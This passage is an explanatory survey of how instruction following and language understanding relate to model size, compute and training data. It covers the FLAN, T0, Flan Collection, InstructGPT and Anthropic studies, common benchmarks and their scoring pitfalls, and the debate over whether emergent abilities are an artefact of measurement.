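# Where language understanding and instruction following emerge in language models, and how to reproduce them in small ones

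## How language models are built, sized and tested

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. After training on enough writing, such a program can compose sentences, answer questions and do what a request asks. How large it has to be for this is less clear. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tried instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, and found that it made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at kinds of task left out of the tuning, while it helped much larger ones. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size.)

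Models about a thirtieth of that size now answer requests. Google announced an instruction-following model with 270 million parameters in *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison reported that it could handle very basic questions, such as the capital of France. Liquid AI has since released a model with 230 million parameters. Parameter count alone cannot explain the change. The newer models also differ from those of 2021 in the content and amount of their training data, and a question about capital cities is a different test from an unfamiliar academic task.

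### The stages of training

Models read and write text in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts a token from the ones before it. As Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, explain, the training procedure then compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and sends the error back through the model to adjust its parameters. This happens over and over, across a vast body of text taken mostly from the web. The average error is the pretraining loss:

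loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A lower loss is better. The loss never reaches zero on real text, because the next word is not always predictable.

Pretraining produces a base model. The formula above does not favour answering a question over continuing it. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model may follow with "Give me a recipe for cake", as though the prompt were part of a list of requests.

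Instruction tuning keeps the same kind of calculation and changes the text. Developers collect k pairs of instructions and good responses, then adjust the parameters to minimise

−(1/k) × Σ log p(response | instruction)

The error is now measured only on the response. The instruction is given as input, and markers in the text show where it ends and the response begins. Many developers then train the model on people's preferences between answers. "Post-training" means everything done to the model after the base model is complete.

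Since 2021, developers have added a stage between pretraining and tuning, called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than tuning that mixes general text with more specialised material such as code, mathematics and text laid out as instructions. If a developer drops the general text entirely, the stage is called continued pretraining instead. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that mid-training has no agreed definition and that the term reportedly came from an OpenAI job description from mid-2024.

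The Allen Institute for AI published the full recipe for one such stage in *Olmo 3* (2025). The stage's 100 billion tokens are about 27% web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions with answers, 8% worked reasoning, 6% instructions and 5% scientific PDFs. The team screened candidate sources with small trials, typically training on 5 billion tokens from the source plus 5 billion of web text and comparing the results with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. It formatted the instruction data as plain text with blank lines between messages, because models trained with special chat markers at this stage later printed them in their answers.

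Most of the instruction share in that recipe, 5 billion tokens, comes from Flan, a collection that grew out of the 2021 experiment. A recent "base" model may therefore already have been trained on billions of tokens of instructions and replies before any tuning, whereas the 2021 base model was trained on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. This matters for any experiment meant to show how little tuning a base model needs. Hewitt and colleagues worked partly with an early 2024 OLMo model because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. They had no such assurance for Llama-2-7B, their other model.

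### The senses of scale

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the amount of computation used in training, or the memory a model uses when it runs.

A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and researchers do not always include these numbers in the parameter count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) left them out, while the 2022 study that produced the model Chinchilla included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. The choice has little effect on the count for a very large model but can change it a lot for a very small one. Gemma 3 270M, for example, has 170 million embedding parameters and only 100 million other parameters.

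Training compute is the total arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). To make a prediction, a model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. That makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimate leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones. The 2020 paper treats this computation as minor when the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token) is more than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. The estimate is therefore too low for a narrow model that reads long documents.

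*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the parameters and training compute of many models. From these figures, the formula gives the approximate token counts in the table for the 8-billion-parameter model of the 2021 experiment, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. For the first row, the formula instead gives the approximate compute from the token count, which comes from *ZynDwarf 1.0*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that reproduces Liquid AI's description of LFM2.5-350M.

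| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-350M | 0.35B | 28,000B | 5.9 × 10²² | 80,000 |
| 2021 experiment, 8B | 8B | 150B | 7 × 10²¹ | 18 |
| GPT-3, 13B | 13B | 295B | 2.3 × 10²² | 23 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1,200B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 17 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 175B | 295B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280B | 300B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 |

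Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same compute to train, although Gopher has four times the parameters. The two GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so within that family more parameters always meant more compute, and comparing models of different sizes cannot separate the effects of parameters and compute. LFM2.5-350M has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the 8B model from 2021 but took about eight times the compute to train.

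*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that recent production models are trained on hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla study recommended roughly 20 to get the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget. Developers accept the extra training cost because a model with fewer parameters is cheaper to run once trained.

The memory a model needs depends on how many parameters it has and the precision with which a device stores them. At the common two bytes each, 270 million parameters take up 540 megabytes. The copy of Gemma 3 270M that Willison tried was a 241-megabyte download, less than a byte per parameter. People can compress models this way by rounding their numbers. A phone can run a model only if it has enough memory, but the memory a model needs doesn't indicate how much training it had. Models called mixtures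 of experts use only some of their parameters on any one token, which reduces computation, but they still need memory for all of them.

### Understanding, following and learning from examples

"Language understanding" covers at least two kinds of skill, which Mahowald and colleagues call formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal, or grammatical, competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. Someone who has it knows that "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are", even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb, and that English permits "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence is using language to get something done in the world. It draws on formal reasoning, factual knowledge, social sense and the ability to keep track of people and objects through a story or conversation.

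Mahowald and colleagues group the meanings of words, and the way they combine in a sentence, with grammar, but they count general knowledge about things as functional competence. In one of their examples of the gap between the two, a model may recognise "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English and still not conclude, when told that the syntax is better, that the semantics is better too.

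Their evidence for the division comes from the human brain. Scans show that the areas active when people read or listen do not respond to arithmetic, logic or computer code, and some people who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess and do sums. This is strong evidence about people, but a neural network need not divide the work in the same way, and experiments on models are needed to find out whether it does.

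Instruction following is the separate ability to do what a request asks, including requests unlike those in the tuning data. A base model that answers a request for a tiramisu recipe with another request may well have the grammar and the facts to write the recipe. A model can also write exactly three bullet points, as asked, when all three are factually wrong.

In-context learning is when a model learns a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given "dog, chien; cat, chat; horse," a model may supply "cheval" without being told to translate. Xie, Liang and colleagues stress in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that pretraining does not explicitly teach this. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), established the terms for different kinds of test. A few-shot test gives as many examples as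 fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, a one-shot test gives one, and a zero-shot test gives only an instruction in words.

*Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) describes examples and instructions as two ways of conveying a task. Many prompts contain both, which makes results harder to interpret. A model that does well with a description and five examples may be using only the examples.

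Much of the argument about size concerns "emergent" abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Typically, scores stay near chance as scale increases, then rise once models pass some threshold, so the rise could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models. They also call a prompting or tuning method emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until models reach a certain size. Instruction tuning as it stood in 2021 is an example.

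The definition does not specify how to measure scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues mainly plot results against training compute, add plots by parameter count, and acknowledge that no single measure captures every aspect of scale. They also do not treat a threshold as fixed, since better data or training could lower it.

### What the standard tests measure

Four tests recur in the research. None of them covers both kinds of competence and instruction following together.

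*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The test suits base models because they don't have to answer anything. Individual people agreed with the answer key 88.6% of the time, so human-level performance is below 100%.

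The test covers only English contrasts that fit a template, and it does not require a model to write. Some of the sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the set for implausible meanings and low variety of structure. Warstadt and colleagues answer the first complaint reasonably well by noting that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the oddness cannot favour either. Low variety is the more serious problem, since a model could do well on the templates but less well on the range of sentences people write.

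MMLU tests knowledge and some reasoning. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The prompt shows up to five solved questions and then a new one, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rates most probable. Random guessing earns 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because free writing is hard to grade, but it means MMLU does not measure whether a model can explain an answer or produce one without seeing the options. A low score can also reflect trouble matching answers to letters, as well as ignorance. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) adds that the questions favor recall and that the single average may combine separable abilities.

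IFEval tests whether a response meets requirements that a program can check. Its 541 prompts, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), use 25 kinds of requirement, such as a minimum number of words, no commas, all capitals, or a given closing phrase. The strict score checks the response unchanged. The loose score also accepts a response that passes after the program removes bold formatting, the first line (such as "Sure, here it is"), or the last line. Each score can be reported as the share of individual requirements met or the share of prompts with every requirement met. The four resulting scores can differ by several points on the same responses, so a result labeled only "IFEval" is ambiguous.

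Zhou and colleagues left out requests such as "write with a funny tone", because no program can judge them. Their checking program also doesn't judge whether the content is correct. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words, so a short answer with the wrong name would pass. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) points to another gap, instructions that go against habits a model acquired in training.

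AlpacaEval comes closest to ordinary use, with 805 requests chosen to resemble those that people typed into an early public chatbot. The tested model and a baseline model both answer each request, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and 50% means a tie. The win rate depends on the baseline, so a model that scores 20% against GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than one that scores 20% against a tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

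The judge also favours long answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model itself to be brief or to be detailed, its win rate ran from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's choices:

probability of winning = logistic(model quality + length difference + difficulty of the request)

The logistic function turns any sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Setting the length term to zero then estimates which answer the judge would have preferred had both been equally long. With this correction, the same change of prompt moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Some length bias remains, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected score still moved between 23% and 29% depending on the length of answer requested. The correction also doesn't address the judge's other limits, so a confident error that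 GPT-4 Turbo misses still doesn't lower the tested model's score.

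## Comparing models of different sizes

To find out how large a model must be to have some ability, researchers can give the same test to models of increasing size and look for the size at which scores rise above guessing. Much of the early evidence for emergent abilities came from such comparisons of models that companies built between 2020 and 2023. Developers have since replaced those models, so the size thresholds describe the models and training methods of those years.

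Such a threshold is approximate, because it is the size of the smallest model that passed, and the true threshold could lie anywhere between that size and the next smaller one tested. One of Google's series went from 8 billion parameters straight to 68 billion. Large models also cost so much to train that developers usually trained only one at each size. Because training involves random choices, researchers cannot separate the effect of size from chance with a single run per size.

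### Thresholds from the 2022 survey

Wei, Tay and colleagues used results from earlier papers to compile a table of more than twenty abilities and the smallest model that had shown each one. The selection below includes the model family because the same ability can appear at a different scale in another family. LaMDA and PaLM are Google model families, and FLAN is LaMDA after instruction tuning.

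| Ability | Family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, after tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40M | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1B | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Following instructions, after tuning | FLAN | 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
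| MMLU, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The largest of these models has 13,500 times the parameters of the smallest, so the survey gives no single size at which language models become capable. The smallest entry is also narrow, since it marks the size at which writing out intermediate steps began to help with one kind of sum.

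On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average in all three families. The threshold at which larger models began to beat guessing differed between families by a factor of four in parameters, but by a factor of less than two in training compute. This suggests that compute predicted the threshold better than parameter count did, though three families with widely spaced model sizes are limited evidence.

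The pattern was less consistent for arithmetic. On a test of 3-digit addition, 3-digit subtraction and 2-digit multiplication, GPT-3's scores rose from near zero at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA's did so only at 68 billion, with over four times the compute. Something other than parameters or compute must explain that gap, perhaps the training text or the way each model splits numbers into tokens.

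The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training to predict text from left to right, and they proposed a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the left-to-right design and scored well above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. More scale was therefore enough to overcome a failure that, at the largest size previously available, had looked like a limit of the design. A model that reads in both directions might still have passed at a smaller size.

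The survey mostly takes each test's scoring as given, and other researchers have since disputed whether some of the jumps come from the scoring.

### Instruction tuning in five sizes

The survey's entry for instruction following is based on a 2021 experiment by Wei, Bosma and colleagues. They started with a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model that had not been tuned for dialogue. They took 62 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation, summarising and judging the sentiment of reviews, and grouped them into 12 clusters by type of task. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that put the task into words, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. Up to three templates reversed the task, so a dataset for judging film reviews also produced requests to write a film review.

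To test a model on an unfamiliar task, the team left that task's whole cluster out of the tuning. For example, a model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was not tuned on any inference dataset. This is stricter than leaving out only the test dataset, and it required a separate tuned model for each cluster tested. Tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, which is very little compared with pretraining.

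The tuned 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. Tuning helped most with tasks that need instructions, such as inference and translation. It helped little with tasks already framed as finishing a sentence or paragraph, and FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tasks.

To compare sizes, the team tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks. It then tested them on three clusters of tasks left out of the tuning: inference, commonsense reasoning, and questions that a model must answer from memory. Tuning substantially raised the scores of the two largest models but lowered those of the other three.

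Wei, Bosma and colleagues offered a possible explanation, which they did not test. Learning 40 tasks might use up a small model's entire capacity, leaving it worse at new tasks. A large model would learn the same tasks, also learn to follow instructions, and have capacity left to apply that skill to new tasks.

They did test whether the instructions mattered, since practice on many tasks might help by itself. As a control, they tuned the model on the same data without the instructions. One version used only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another added a short label naming the task and dataset. The scores below are averages over four kinds of unfamiliar task.

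| Prompts in tuning | Prompts in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Input only | Instructions | 37.3 |

The lowest score makes instructions look more valuable than they are, because that model was tested with a form of prompt it had never seen in tuning. The model with dataset names in both tuning and testing did not have this problem, and it still scored about eight points below FLAN. It did better than FLAN on inference (60.2 against 56.2), but largely because of one dataset with only 56 test examples. The control is good evidence that the large model learned something from the wording of instructions, but the team ran it only on that model, so it does not show what the small models learned.

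### Lower thresholds with other models and data

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reported a gain from nearly the same method in much smaller models. The study used T5, a family of Google models with an encoder-decoder architecture. The encoder reads the whole prompt and can use later words to interpret earlier ones, and the decoder writes the answer. T5's developers had trained it mainly to fill in words removed from web text, using 1 trillion tokens, and then on ordinary next-token prediction for another 100 billion tokens.

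The tuned model, T0, had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as the largest GPT-3. T0 matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on nine of 11 datasets, which came from four kinds of task absent from its tuning, and it beat the untuned T5 on all 11. Tuning also helped the 3-billion-parameter version, although it had harmed an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model.

The comparison with GPT-3 is weaker than the comparison with untuned T5 because GPT-3's developers reported results for one prompt per dataset, whereas T0's scores are medians over several. When Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten different prompts for one inference dataset, it scored near chance on nine, with a median of 53%. Wording also affected T0. Its median score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, rose from 34% to 58% when the team removed the instructions from the prompt.

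Sanh and colleagues proposed that their result differed from the LaMDA result because T5 had been trained to fill in missing words and because their prompts were more varied. Thirty-six contributors wrote the prompts in their own styles. In one prompt, the user poses as a Quora administrator who needs to know whether to merge two questions.

Their own experiments only partly support the second reason. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on eight of the 11 test datasets, whereas Wei, Bosma and colleagues had found that extra templates made almost no difference. But tuning with a single prompt per dataset already gave a substantial gain over untuned T5, so variety cannot fully explain why tuning helped one model and harmed the other.

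The amount of pretraining text is another possible explanation. T5 had processed 1.1 trillion tokens, against about 150 billion for the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model. The 2022 survey lists the training compute of the 11-billion-parameter T5 as 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. In proportion to its size, the 3-billion version would have taken about 9 × 10²¹, close to the 7 × 10²¹ of the LaMDA model. The two models thus responded to tuning in opposite ways despite similar training compute. They differed in architecture, training objective, amount of text and tuning prompts, and neither team ran an experiment that separates the effects of these differences.

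Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested the capacity explanation better in *The Flan Collection*. They tuned T5 models of 80 million, 250 million, 780 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on random selections of 8 to 1,836 tasks, then tested them on MMLU, which was not in the tuning data. Scores rose steadily each time the number of tasks multiplied, and only the 80-million-parameter model peaked before reaching all 1,836 tasks.

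If 40 tasks had used up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,836 should have been far too many for one with 250 million. The result is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, at least for T5. Capacity did seem to matter for tasks in the tuning data. Scores on those tasks peaked when models were tuned on around 200 tasks and then fell, but they fell less in larger models.

Longpre and colleagues also tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model on different data. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 35.6% on MMLU after tuning on Super-Natural Instructions, 41.4% with the 2021 FLAN data, 46.1% with an expanded version of the T0 data and 50.3% with their new collection. When they removed the reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer, from the new collection, the model scored only 41.7%. OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, scored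 49.1%.

A 3-billion-parameter model had therefore passed a test that the previous year's survey had found to require at least 70 billion parameters. The two results are not quite comparable, because the survey covered models without tuning. Many questions in the Flan data are also multiple-choice, as in MMLU, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. The gain is still useful to anyone who needs a small model to answer such questions.

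### Preferences of human raters

Academic datasets are a limited test of instruction following, because people mostly ask for other things. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's own interface. They trained GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters in three steps:

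1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the team tuned GPT-3 on them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A separate 6-billion-parameter model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences.
3. The tuned model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

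The reward model gives each answer a score. Its training minimises, over pairs of answers to the same prompt, the average of

−log logistic(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)

This quantity is small when the preferred answer has a much higher score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples to make it follow instructions. The test prompts came from people already using an early InstructGPT, which could have favoured the new models, but the results were similar with prompts written for the original GPT-3. Raters who had not supplied any of the training data had similar preferences.

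The result comes from comparing a small tuned model with a large untuned one. It shows that tuning can matter more to raters than a hundredfold difference in size, but it gives little information about how much the small model knows. Size still mattered on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The larger InstructGPT models gave more truthful and informative answers than GPT-3, while the 1.3-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

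Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data. Raters preferred InstructGPT of the same size to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A threshold measured on academic tasks, such as the 68 billion parameters in the survey, may therefore be a poor guide to how models handle ordinary requests.

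### Helpful and harmless behaviour

Making a model behave well can reduce its ability at other tasks, an effect known as an alignment tax. Researchers at Anthropic measured how this tax varied with size in seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. All seven had the same design and were trained on 400 billion tokens of the same text. Comparing them is therefore cleaner than comparing models from different families, although compute still rises with parameter count.

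In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) first tried a prompt instead of training. Before each test question they placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant gives polite and accurate help. On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that the prompt confused the small models.

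That explanation may not apply to every task. On Lambada, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly, and the drop did not depend much on model size. The models in the Python tests also had extra training on code alone. This may have reduced the small models' ability to use ordinary prose, which would make a long conversation in the prompt more of a hindrance.

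The prompt also helped larger models more. When Askell and colleagues had the models continue the beginnings of toxic texts, the prompt made the continuations less toxic, with the larger reductions at about 12 billion parameters.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained language models of several sizes on people's preferences between answers, then tested them on knowledge, common sense, trivia and story completion. After this training, small models did worse on many of these tests. The 13-billion-parameter and 52-billion-parameter models improved on average when the prompt contained no examples and stayed about the same when it contained some. Models with extra training on code showed the same pattern on programming problems.

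Bai and colleagues warned that studies of small models could mislead people about large ones. Their own results could likewise mislead anyone building a small assistant. They collected their preference data mainly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the answers were typical of a large model and may not suit a small one. The size of the alignment tax also depends on the method, and Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced theirs by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the final training step.

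Another test was whether models would avoid bias when asked to. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments on models trained with human feedback, in which this ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and usually improved with further size and training. The paper proposes that models of this size, unlike smaller ones, can follow instructions and have learned complex ideas about harm, such as stereotyping and discrimination.

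Later work lowered this threshold too. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) reports that models with 3.8 billion parameters could reduce bias on request if their developers had tuned them for safety. Small models were still worse at understanding social norms. This fits the half of Ganguli and colleagues' explanation in which knowledge of norms depends on size, but suitable tuning may give small models the ability to follow instructions.

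*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) disputes that models have the concepts Ganguli and colleagues attributed to them. It tests whether models are sensitive to moral differences and analyzes their internal activity, and concludes that they lack this sensitivity and do not use outside feedback effectively when correcting themselves. If so, a model may produce less biased answers on request without having those concepts.

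The ability to use written feedback showed one of the steepest improvements with model size. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) gave models a sentence with up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones. An answer counted only if it matched the target sentence exactly. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the models it offered, so the parameter counts below are outside estimates, except for the largest.

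| Parameters | GPT-3, correct | InstructGPT, correct |
|---|---|---|
| about 350M | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| about 1.3B | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| about 6.7B | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175B | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could use feedback accurately, and used only those in their main summarising experiments. Their results are less clear-cut. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 got about eight times as many sentences right as the next size down, with a standard error of under one point. Exact matching also gives no credit to a model that removes two of the three words. InstructGPT's extra training did not help at the two larger sizes, even though the task requires following a precise instruction. Raters' preferences and exact compliance seem to have measured different skills.

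### Tests that change with the model

Comparing models of different sizes assumes that the test measures the same thing in each of them. Bai and colleagues found that this assumption failed when they listed the possible answers in multiple-choice prompts, which tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. Scores therefore appeared to rise suddenly with size, which the team called "arguably misleading". Part of the jump came from a better ability to use a list of options rather than more knowledge of the subject.

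Human raters can miss differences between the largest models. Askell and colleagues had online workers choose between the answers of prompted models of different sizes, then converted the choices into ratings like those used in chess. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, with no sign of a threshold, but hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attributed the plateau to the workers, who had only brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly, rather than to the two largest models being equally capable.

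Another difficulty is that a model can complete a familiar task correctly without using the instruction. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by keeping the task the same and changing the words the model must answer with. For a favourable film review, the instruction might call for the natural answer "positive", a neutral one such as "foo", or the reversed label, "negative". Each of the nine datasets has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

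With natural and neutral labels, larger models generally did better. Models of up to 30 billion parameters did worse with neutral labels than with natural ones, but the strongest OpenAI models of the time did almost equally well with both. With reversed labels, the scores of the Flan-T5 models fell and then rose as size increased from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, while the larger of two OPT-IML models did worse than the smaller. Both families scored well below 50%.

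A score below chance means the model often recognised the right category but gave the usual label despite the instruction. On such a test, a model that gets better at the underlying task can appear to get worse at following instructions. Larger OpenAI models did better, but even GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower with reversed labels than with natural ones.

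## Scoring the same models in other ways

The size thresholds found so far depend on how each test scores a model's output. Many tests give a point only for an answer that matches the key exactly, so an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as gibberish. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such scoring produces many of the sudden jumps in ability. According to the paper, models improve steadily with size, but the scoring hides most of the improvement until it is nearly complete.

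### How exact matching can produce a jump

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets a 10-token answer entirely right with probability p^10, and makes 10 × (1 − p) mistakes on average.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 10 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
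| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five mistakes but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one mistake and adds about 55 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to model size through the loss, which falls in a regular way as models grow. Since the loss on a token is −log p, for an answer of L tokens:

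chance of a fully right answer ≈ p^L = exp(−loss per token)^L

The longer the answer, the larger a model must be before its score rises visibly above zero. The formula assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not really true, but its curves look much like the published ones.

A short test makes the effect worse. A model whose true score is 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions, so it may look incapable. On 10,000 questions it would get about ten right. Testing few large models also makes the effect worse, because the whole rise in score can fall between two neighbouring points on the graph.

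### What became smooth

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two 2-digit numbers and add two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact matching, scores on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. The team then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

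They also kept exact matching and generated more test questions. Every model then scored above chance, and scores fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. This is good evidence about arithmetic, since the models' outputs did not change between the two scorings. It is weaker evidence about how performance improves at the top of the range, where the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

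Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The experiment shows that scoring can create a jump, but not whether it created any particular jump in a language model.

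To examine other reported jumps, the team used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 survey, had labelled the emergent abilities in its results by hand. More than 92% of them appeared under two kinds of score, exact match and multiple choice. These are also very common ways to score a task, so many of the jumps would appear under them even if the scoring did not cause the jumps.

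The team also calculated an "emergence score" for each combination of task, metric and model family. In essence it is

(highest result − lowest result) / typical change from one model size to the next

with a minus sign if the lowest result came from the larger model. At most five of the 39 metrics produced any emergent combination. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that disputes the claim that the jumps "evaporate", notes that a combination had to score over 100 to count, and calls this a stringent threshold. The objection is fair. If results wander by a point between most sizes and then climb by 50 points, the emergence score is only 50.

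Chance may also explain some of the jumps. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, or about 88,000 combinations, and a few of those would probably show a sharp rise by luck.

Lastly, the team re-scored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA models had shown jumps. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. The jumps disappeared, although other researchers have since questioned this result.

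Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported emergent abilities come from the researchers' analysis. They did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. They could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private.

### The first replies

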